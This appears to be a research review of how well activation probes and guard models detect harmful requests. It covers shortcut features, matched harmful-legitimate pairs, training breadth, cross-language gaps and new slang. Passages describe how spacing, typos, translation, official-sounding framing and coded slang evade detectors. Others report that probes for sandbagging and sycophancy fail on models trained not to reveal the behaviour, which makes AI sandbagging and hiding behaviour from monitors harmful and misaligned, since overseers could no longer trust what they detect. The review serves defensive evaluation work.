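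This comparison does not show that the probes work by counting words. Wang and colleagues also did not run the word counter on the unfamiliar sets. Probes on the model's first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine the words, also reached 94 to 98 per cent on familiar data, so that test was easy whatever the method.

The second experiment separates sentence pattern from meaning. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harm should not flag these rewrites, but the probes flagged 63 to 92 per cent of them, depending on the model and the datasets.

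GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions to remove the old sentence pattern. The table shows the share of prompts flagged before and after this rewording, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmless, old pattern | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
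| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Both versions are harmless, so the difference must come from the wording. This is the best evidence in the study that these probes responded to form. But the pattern they responded to could be as simple as punctuation. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while Alpaca's instructions usually do not. Punctuation alone separates the two sets almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues' probes use only the last token of the prompt, where this difference would be especially easy to detect, and a rewrite that keeps the prompt's structure would probably keep its full stop.

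The experiment also doesn't test harmful requests in new words, the case that matters most for coverage. The reworded prompts were all harmless, so a probe that treats anything unfamiliar as harmless would pass. The low recall on HarmBench and AdvBench suggests that these probes behaved roughly this way.

### Why a score far below chance is suspicious

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper listed on the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference site, tests whether a probe can still find harmful prompts after the words that best predict the label are removed. On several models, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

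A probe that could no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe gives the harmless prompt the higher score in more than nine out of ten harmful-harmless pairs. Reversing the sign of every score would raise AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separate the two groups very well, but the probe ranks them in the wrong order.

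A made-up detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds 5 points for the word "fever" and 0.1 points for every word in the question. If all questions have ten words and all fever questions contain "fever" once, the fever questions score 6 and the others score 1, so AUROC is 1. Deleting "fever" leaves the fever questions with nine words and a score of 0.9, while the others still score 1. AUROC falls to 0 because the deletion shortened the fever questions, even though no part of the detector lowers a question's score for being about fever.

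The collapse in *The Illusion of Intent* is therefore good evidence that the probes depended on particular words. The reversal suggests that removing the words also introduced a new difference between the groups, or exposed one that the words had outweighed. Removing words can also make a request harmless. "How do I make a bomb?" is not dangerous without its last word, so a low score would be correct.

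Deception probes have also produced reversed rankings. In a small test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one dataset of honest and deceptive answers had an average AUROC of 0.47 on other datasets, compared with about 0.9 on their own. Probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance did worst, at 0.16 to 0.27. The role-play data was free dialogue and the underperformance data was multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have picked up the format. These results are weak evidence about larger models.

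### Same vocabulary, different request

A better test keeps the vocabulary and changes the writer's intent. XSTest includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of these questions.

Tsatsos also used XSTest for training, so alarming words appeared equally in both classes, and tested each probe only on types of question missing from its training data. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On these questions, the activations contained information that word and letter patterns did not.

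On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method, the probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt looks. OR-Bench's labels come from automatic moderation, so some of these apparent errors could be labelling mistakes.

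Schwarz's harder test uses 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request about the same topic. The probes' AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.86, and at the old thresholds they blocked most of the legitimate requests.

The first comparison is with classifiers that used only words or letter sequences and were trained on the same prompts as the probes. Their AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts but only 0.54 to 0.57 on the matched pairs, little better than guessing. AUROC fell less for the probes, which therefore relied on more than word counts.

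In the second comparison, which was within pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs. AUROC was lower because it also compares requests from different pairs. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.5, and their partners score 0.8 and 0.4. Both pairs are in the right order, but a threshold low enough to catch the second harmful request also blocks the first legitimate one. This would happen if the score depended mainly on how dangerous the topic is and only slightly on what the writer wants done.

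The choice between meaning and wording is too simple, because a probe can respond to a text's topic, which is part of its meaning, without capturing the concept of a harmful request. A probe that detects dangerous topics could recognise many new wordings of a harmful request, but it would also flag what researchers, moderators and security staff write about those topics.

Schwarz's probes blocked at most 1.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, far fewer than the 40 to 80 per cent that Wang and colleagues report. The two studies used different training prompts, layers, tokens and thresholds, so it is hard to say which difference mattered, but Schwarz's result shows that probes don't have to react to every alarming word. However, a low false positive rate on XSTest is weak evidence that a probe responds to meaning, because the two text-only classifiers flagged only 0.8 and 4.8 per cent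 of the same questions even though they barely distinguished the matched requests.

Fitting the probe in other ways reduced one kind of error but increased another. Schwarz trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations, including small neural networks. These classifiers blocked at most 21 per cent of the legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones.

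### What the model can answer and what the probe can detect

When Wang and colleagues instructed three of the host models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the models did much better than the probes. They correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench and at least 99.8 per cent of those in Alpaca and Dolly. The probes for these three models had caught between 2 and 43 per cent of the harmful prompts.

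These datasets are public and well known, so the models may have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues also did not ask the models directly about the harmless rewrites or XSTest, so the comparison leaves out the hardest cases. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points means that the probes' failures cannot be explained by the host model being unable to recognise a harmful request.

Two explanations are possible. The activations the probe uses may not contain information about whether the input is harmful, because a model that has not been asked about harm may not compute this at that point. Or they may contain it, but the probe may have learned a different direction in training.

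David and Fomin tested the first explanation by adding a short instruction after the user's message and applying the probe at the end of that instruction. The instruction asked the model to begin its response by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign". The system then discards the instruction, so the answer the user receives stays the same. They used 13 datasets and left each one out of training in turn. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with no instruction.

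| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as "A" or "B", undefined | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The average gain was modest, but on Llama the figure for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. So some of the gap comes from what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. Strangely, the undefined labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as real ones, though they should have done little if the instruction helped by focusing the model on harm. Perhaps any request to classify makes the model summarise what kind of text it has received. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe then detects harm itself. Naming the real classes did help at a strict threshold, which allows only 1 per cent of harmless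 prompts to set off the detector.

Schwarz compared the model's answer with the probe's score more directly, using 151 matched pairs and Qwen 2.5 32B. Inserting spaces or underscores into the text barely affected the model, which still picked out the harmful request about 98 per cent of the time, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73 with spaces and 0.72 with underscores. In 135 pairs, the model was right both with and without the spaces, and the probe flagged the original harmful request. In 50 of those pairs, the probe no longer flagged the harmful request once the spaces were added.

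The probe was at a disadvantage in this test because it used only the first 64 tokens of each request. The added characters pushed the rest of the text past that limit, while the model had all of it. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that even ordinary typing errors break probes that have an AUROC of 0.998 on clean text.

The gap is different when the concept is the model's own behaviour, because a system prompt or the model's written reasoning often gives the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* covers bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Removing the revealing passages from the probe's input lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

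The same study also trained models to behave in these ways without writing about it. The sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51 on such a model, about chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. For bias, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. Part of the drop could come from the change of model. The result contradicts the idea that a probe automatically picks up whatever the model represents internally. Relying on the text is not in itself a fault in a detector of harmful requests, since the request is in the text.

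By contrast, in *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes detected sabotage by AI agents more accurately than language models that monitored the same steps from the outside.

### Is narrow training data to blame?

Defenders of probes can reply that Wang and colleagues used training data that was too limited. With one harmful and one harmless dataset, a probe can separate the two just by recognising which dataset each prompt came from. On this view, a probe trained on better examples would respond to harm.

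Llorente-Saguer's results show that a small training set can be enough for some kinds of transfer. The method takes 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, strips the final punctuation, and finds a direction that ranks the harmful prompts higher. The average AUROC over 12 small models was 0.98 on a test set that also included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the harmless half of XSTest, none used in training. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the probe caught 80 per cent of harmful ones. The result also held for models whose refusal behaviour had been removed, so the probe was not just detecting that the model was about to refuse.

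These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Llorente-Saguer set the threshold on the test data, which removes the problem of a shifted threshold. The test also mixed new sources with held-out prompts from the two training sets. AdvBench consists of direct instructions, which may be closer in form to the new harmful sets than questions are. Schwarz's probes, which followed nearly the same recipe, did just as well on ordinary prompts but failed on the matched pairs. A probe that detects dangerous topics could therefore transfer well between public sets of blunt harmful requests.

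Llorente-Saguer also found that the direction depends on how one summarises the activations across tokens. Taking each activation's highest value over all tokens gave a direction about 73 degrees away from the one for the last token alone, yet each direction still ranked prompts well when applied to the other summary. This is evidence against a single "harm" direction that any sensible training would find.

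Fomin's experiment is the better test of the reply, because each probe trained on 16 datasets. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B used the final layer and the last token of the user's message, much like Wang and colleagues' probe for the same model. Its results on the three datasets that both studies used were much better:

| Dataset, absent from training | Wang and colleagues, two training sets | Fomin, 16 training sets |
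|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful), flagged | 15.2–41.7% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful), flagged | 7.5–29.0% | 42.8% |
| Dolly (harmless), flagged | 5.8–14.0% | 0.4% |

Recall rose and false alarms fell, so a shifted threshold cannot explain the improvement. The studies differ in other ways, and some of Fomin's training sets may resemble the one left out, but the table is strong evidence that narrow data caused much of Wang and colleagues' result.

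Even with this variety in the training data, AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on left-out datasets than on those represented in training, depending on the model. Performance on a particular dataset was also hard to predict. InjecAgent contains attacks hidden in the data that an AI agent receives from its tools. When this dataset was left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9 per cent of its attacks and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

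Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier ignore the source of its data. The best raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75. The worst method removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one left-out dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, probably because those directions also carry information about harm. If all the harmful prompts about email attacks come from one collection, the features that identify that collection are nearly the same as those that identify email attacks.

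An imperfect probe can still outperform the alternatives. At similar false positive rates (3.7 per cent for the probe and 3.0 for Llama Guard), Fomin's probe caught 60 per cent of jailbreaks from datasets left out of its training, while Llama Guard caught 29. The probe also caught 53 per cent of malicious instructions hidden in documents and emails, compared with 27 for Llama Guard. Llama Guard was far better at detecting plain harmful requests, which its developers built it to do, catching 97 per cent compared with the probe's 65.

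Schwarz's matched pairs can also test the reply. When Schwarz trained new probes on some of the pairs and tested them on held-out pairs, AUROC was between 0.98 and 0.995. The same probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other collections of pairs. The activations therefore contain enough information to tell these requests apart, but the original probes had not learned to use it.

But the new probes may have learnt another shortcut. Classifiers that used only word or letter counts also reached an AUROC of 0.95 after training on the 70 pairs, and for the three models tested, the activations added no measurable information beyond the text. Language models wrote the requests and may have worded harmful and legitimate ones in consistently different ways. Success on pairs from similar sources does not rule out that the probes rely on these differences.

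Schwarz avoided that problem with a third set of probes, trained on a separate collection of about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The best method had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 on the 70 pairs and scored the harmful request above the legitimate one in every pair. With thresholds from that separate collection, it and a related method caught 87 to 97 per cent of the harmful requests and blocked 13 to 26 per cent of the legitimate ones, far fewer than the original probes blocked. Schwarz also changed the input format and the way of summarising the activations, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the broader data alone. On the other three collections of pairs, recall was lower, between 56 and 91 per cent.

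More training data may not eliminate every false alarm. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes for chemical and biological weapons still flagged harmless scientific text, even though their training data already included plenty of it. They partly blame the rule for combining token scores, because it lets a few technical terms decide the verdict. When they required several passages to support a verdict, recall at a false positive rate of 1 per cent rose by about a third.

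Developers also have to obtain the broader data. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), extending its probes from cyberattacks to biological weapons will require new training data, policies and tests. Developers can plan for a new category because they know what it is, but they cannot plan for wordings they have never seen.

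## Does detection learnt in one language work in another?

Translating a request changes almost every word but keeps the meaning. A detector that has learnt the concept should therefore classify the request the same way in Swahili as in English, if the underlying model understands Swahili and the translation is correct. When a detector misses a request in Swahili, it may not have learnt the concept, the model may not understand Swahili well enough, or the translation may be wrong.

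Researchers usually sort languages by how much training text is available. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) defines a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and high-resource if it makes up more than 1 per cent.

### Refusals by language

Aziz and colleagues gave three open models the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in 23 languages. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused in seven of those languages, with harmful prompts before the slash and harmless ones after it.

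| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| Japanese | 80.8 / 0.8 | 89.7 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 0.6 |
| Hindi | 66.3 / 3.4 | 92.7 / 1.4 | 67.0 / 1.2 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |

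The models' average refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9 per cent in high-resource languages to 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. Llama also did badly in Japanese, which has plenty of text, so the amount of text is not the only factor. Qwen refused harmless prompts in Yoruba almost as often as harmful ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether the prompt was harmful.

The automatic judge counted garbled or irrelevant answers as failures to refuse, so the low figures do not all mean that the model gave dangerous help. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers read answers from the same Qwen model, and they found its Amharic severely corrupted.

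Gaps also occur in languages with more text, but they are smaller. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5 per cent of XSTest's harmful prompts in English, 80.6 per cent in Bengali and 69.5 per cent in Turkish. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human reviewers, found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that results were weakest on jailbreaks.

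Commercial models show a less regular pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 16 models from five companies. They tested each model at up to four randomness settings, 61 configurations in all, and collected ten replies to each prompt. GPT models often had their highest failure rate in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations had theirs in English: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five.

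Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of the English prompts, compared with 15.4 per cent in Javanese, 14.7 in Swahili and 12.3 in Bengali. Failure to understand the other languages seems to explain little of the gap, because the rates rose by less than one point when the researchers removed replies that showed incomprehension. On a second set of prompts, English was again the worst language for 22 of 53 configurations, but eight of these were GPT configurations and fewer were Grok's. The reversal therefore appears on more than one test, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for it.

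### Why a prompt fails in one language

A failure rate combines the model's general safety, the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language and anything peculiar to that prompt in that language. Zhang and colleagues separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Their model is

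P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ is the model's adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α is large for prompts that separate safer models sharply from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there.

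Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and all other terms are zero. The chance of a safe reply is then σ(2), or 88 per cent. If τ is 3 for the Bengali version of the prompt, the chance drops to σ(−1), or 27 per cent, even though neither the model nor the language is worse in general.

Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, but some of the largest values come from mistranslations. The prompt with the highest τ is about hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali version is about warming the car up. In Chinese, a prompt about drugging somebody's drink became a question about secretly drinking it. A detector that doesn't flag these translations has made no error, because they no longer contain the harmful request. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, although native speakers were supposed to have produced the test set.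 They also checked 30 perfect translations with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a request for somebody's US Social Security number.

Zhang and colleagues also report that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, perhaps because models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages. The evidence for theft is weak because it relies heavily on one prompt. Theft has the highest average τ among the 100 largest gaps (4.0, over 18 prompt-language pairs), but at least eight of these pairs are translations of the hot-wiring prompt. Without them, the average is about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination.

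### Guard models by language

Guard models have similar gaps. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) checked two guards' verdicts on chatbot replies against human labels, using 50 harmful prompts per language.

| Language | Qwen's guard | Gemma's guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

With only 50 replies, the true rate behind a measured 70 per cent could easily be anywhere from 57 to 83. The human labellers read Korean translations of all the replies, so some of the disagreement in other languages may come from the translation. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of guards in African languages, found a similar pattern, with every family of models scoring highest when everything was in English.

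Training on more languages seems to close most of the gap for those languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a guard on English and ten Indian languages. The guard's F1 on prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the others. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a guard can fail in another language because its training never exercised its decision boundary there, even if the underlying model can reason in that language. IndicGuard's result fits this explanation, but it does not show how well the guard works in Indian languages it wasn't trained on.

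### Recognising harm and acting on it

When a model answers a harmful Swahili request that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to represent the request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm but still not refused. Aziz and colleagues argue that the second failure is more common in the models they tested.

The harmfulness direction v is the average activation for harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages minus the average for harmless ones, scaled to length 1. A prompt's harmfulness score is v · h, where h is the prompt's activation. In most of the 23 languages, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85, including several languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

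The direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers removed it from the activations at a middle layer, the refusal rate for harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero for Qwen and to below 15 per cent for the other two models. Adding the direction in low-resource languages restored many refusals, but the researchers had to add more of it than in high-resource languages because harmful prompts started from lower scores. The scores in low-resource languages therefore still mostly rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the threshold separating the two is lower.

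### A classifier built from ten languages

To use the scores for detection, Aziz and colleagues built what they call a low-rank classifier:

1. For each of the ten high-resource languages, compute a separate harmfulness direction from the average activations.
2. Stack the ten directions and use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main axes of a set of vectors, to get ten perpendicular axes.
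3. Measure a prompt's activations along these axes, which replaces several thousand numbers with ten.
4. Train a logistic regression, a linear classifier like the basic probe, on these ten numbers. The training data are the prompts in high-resource languages plus a few harmful and harmless ones in the target language.
5. Set the threshold that gives the best F1 on the target-language examples, then freeze everything and test on new prompts.

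Ten axes can contain all ten directions, so step 2 loses none of the information in them. The classifier is "low-rank" only in comparison with the thousands of activations it doesn't use. Using ten axes instead of one raised the average F1 in low-resource languages from 0.776 to 0.810.

One or two harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones were often enough to improve the threshold noticeably for the single pooled direction. Learning a new direction from so few examples usually worked worse than keeping the old direction and adjusting the threshold.

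To test whether the gain came only from the new threshold, the researchers compared the classifier with a random axis whose threshold was set using the same target-language examples. The classifier beat this control for all three models at every number of examples above zero, so the axes from high-resource languages do carry information about harm. The control used only one random axis, while the classifier has ten trained ones, so ten random axes with the same training would have been a stronger control.

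The most similar competing method is *OMNIGUARD* (2025), which also trains a classifier on a model's internal activations. It uses the layer where translations of the same sentence have the most similar activations, and averages the activations over the prompt. It outperformed two multilingual guard models, DuoGuard and PolyGuard, on languages absent from training. When Aziz and colleagues retrained OMNIGUARD on their own data, the simpler low-rank classifier did about as well or better.

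Calibration examples from one language can also help in other languages. On Gemma, a classifier with examples from one low-resource language reached an F1 of 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in the others. The figures were 0.843 and 0.792 on Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 on Llama, so an operator could not rely on this for every model.

Aziz and colleagues then used the classifier to control refusals. Their program adds the harmfulness direction to the activations if the classifier flags a prompt, and removes it otherwise. With 32 examples of each kind, this raised refusals of harmful prompts in low-resource languages from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, and of harmless ones from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent. On Qwen, the classifier flagged 83.6 per cent of harmful Amharic prompts, but the model still did not refuse more than half of them all after the program added the direction. Blocking flagged prompts outright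 would avoid these failures.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, whose ordinary instructions are easy to tell from harmful requests. In English, probes that separated such prompts almost perfectly did much worse when harmful and harmless requests shared a topic. A direction that tracks dangerous topics rather than harm could therefore produce the study's results in every language.

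Balani and Panda (2026) tested this objection in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained one probe on English prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, and another on XSTest, where 250 harmless prompts resemble 200 harmful ones. They then tested each probe on machine translations. The table gives the AUROC on Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
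| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the easy prompts, the probe appears to work in every language. On XSTest, its ranking of prompts gets worse in the low-resource languages and is close to chance in Amharic, which no change of threshold could fix. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave nearly the same result (0.547 in Amharic).

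The probes were trained on the English originals of all the translated prompts used to test them. A high score in Spanish therefore shows that they can classify a translation that is close to a training prompt, which is easier than classifying a new request. They had the same advantage in Amharic, so their performance there is weaker than the score suggests.

Poor translation is the main alternative explanation. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how many short letter sequences matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but between the easy and the hard prompts, AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so general translation quality is an unlikely cause. However, XSTest's harmless prompts often depend on a double meaning, and one mistranslated word can change the label while barely changing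 the match score.

The way the model splits words into tokens may also contribute. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for the equivalent of one English word, and about one in Mandarin. But Hindi needs slightly more tokens than Amharic, and detection declined far less in Hindi. With only nine languages, the researchers could not separate the effect of token counts from that of scarce training data.

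### Do the results for African languages conflict?

Oppong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Aziz and colleagues. They compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili on three open models. For each language they subtracted the average activations of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones, then calculated how much of the English difference r_en appears in the other language's difference r:

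retained component = (r_en · r) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

If the two differences are identical, the result is 100 per cent. For literal translations, it was between −7.4 and 8.6 per cent in every case except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27.3 per cent. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models represent safety mostly separately for each language.

The two studies share two models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two languages (Amharic and Swahili), and Balani and Panda used the same Qwen model.

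| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues | Balani and Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnt from | Ten languages | English | English |
| Harmless prompts | Alpaca, translated | Different datasets for different languages | Alpaca or XSTest, translated |
| Measure | AUROC | Retained component | AUROC |
| Qwen, Swahili | Well above chance | −1.1% | 0.99 easy, 0.79 hard |
| Qwen, Amharic | Well above chance | −1.2% | 0.98 easy, 0.56 hard |

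Part of the disagreement arises because the measures differ. The retained component compares the gap between harmful and harmless prompts across languages, while AUROC also depends on how widely the scores spread, so detection can be excellent even when the retained component is small and positive. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 along the English direction in English and 1 in Swahili, and harmless prompts average 0 in both. The retained component is 10 per cent. If the Swahili scores for each group follow a bell curve, AUROC is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and 0.64 with a standard deviation of 2.

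The negative values are harder to reconcile because they mean that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. AUROC would then be below 0.5 if the scores had roughly that shape. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the discrepancy for Qwen, because the two studies used neighbouring layers (15 and 16).

The harmless prompts are a more likely reason. Oppong and colleagues took them from one dataset for English, another for Twi, another for Amharic and another for Hausa and Swahili. Each difference therefore mixes harm with whatever else distinguishes the harmful prompts from that dataset, such as length or topic. Two languages could represent harm identically and still have a low retained component. Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the same prompts into every language.

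Their evidence therefore better supports the narrow claim that some information about harm carries over between languages. It does not establish that the concept carries over fully, because Balani and Panda's probe lost most of its ability to rank the harder prompts in Amharic. A few examples in the target language can restore much of the detection of obviously harmful requests, but where harmful and harmless requests look alike, the representation itself seems to be weak in some languages.

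### Literal translation and local wording

Translated prompts may also differ from how native speakers phrase things. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers on their team rewrite the literal translations in more natural local wording. The rewriting changed the retained component by at most 3.2 points. The average probability of a standard refusal phrase was 1.05 per cent for literal prompts and 1.15 per cent for local ones. The first measure has the same problem with harmless prompts, and the second misses refusals that are phrased differently. Some rewrites were also very light, such as a Swahili prompt about a fake bank account in which only the word for "fake" changed.

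Larger changes had larger effects in *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This test covers 13 language settings and is based on local AI regulations. Its basic harmful prompts state a violation fairly plainly, and the refined versions put it in official-sounding language with details from local institutions. The table shows recall, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Guard | Basic prompts | Refined prompts |
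|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% (3%) | 3% (1%) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% (6%) | 4% (0%) |
| PolyGuard | 67% (22%) | 21% (2%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% (27%) | 72% (0%) |

Translation cannot explain the drop, because both versions are in the same language and English is one of the 13 settings. The official tone alone may have made prompts look harmless, much as softer wording did in Karne's English experiment. Recall was low even on the basic prompts, partly because these guards apply their developers' rules, which may not match a country's regulations. Only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each prompt.

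*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The benchmark's "probes" are 14 test prompts per language, not classifiers on activations. Gemini refused about 90 per cent of these prompts in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 in Igbo, 40 in Hausa and 35 in Igala, a language with about two million speakers.

We cannot tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from language, because the English prompts ask for harmful help directly, while the others use a framing such as folklore, historical research or a role for a traditional ruler. Faruna argues that language matters more than framing, and reports that Gemini also refused most framed requests in English, but gives no figures for them. In Karne's experiment, indirect wording alone caused a drop of similar size.

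Faruna's program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an English phrase such as "I cannot" or is under 20 words long. It would miss a longer refusal written in Yoruba, which would make the gap look too large. Testing the English prompts in their framed form, with native speakers judging the replies in every language, would separate the effect of language from that of framing.

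## Can classifiers recognise slang, ciphers and private codes?

A good translator can turn a Swahili request into English, but translation doesn't help when people use ordinary words in a new sense, replace the letters, or agree on a meaning in private. These cases differ in who knows the meaning. A community knows its own slang, euphemisms and dog whistles, whose meanings change over time. A dog whistle sounds harmless to most people but has a second, often hostile, meaning for a particular audience. Anyone can look up a public encoding such as Morse code, but only the people who agreed on a private code know what it means.

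### Slang that is newer than the detector

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, collected 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a harmful meaning. "Android", for example, became an insult for people seen as low-class, because social media users contrasted it with Apple. The researchers tested moderation services and language models on 490 harmful sentences containing such terms and 134 sentences that used the terms harmlessly. The table shows the share of harmful sentences flagged, with separate figures for terms that Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from 2024, already recognised and those it did not.

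| System | All harmful sentences | Terms Qwen 2.5 7B knew | Terms it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation service | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective API | 5.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Best of three other Chinese services | 26.3% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
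| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained for the task | 87.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| The same, with web search | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |

Baidu's service caught none of the new terms, but this is weak evidence about slang because it also caught none of the ordinary abusive sentences in a second test. Google's service had a higher F1 on ordinary abuse (60 per cent) than on new terms (11 per cent), but one of the other Chinese services scored slightly lower on ordinary abuse than on new terms.

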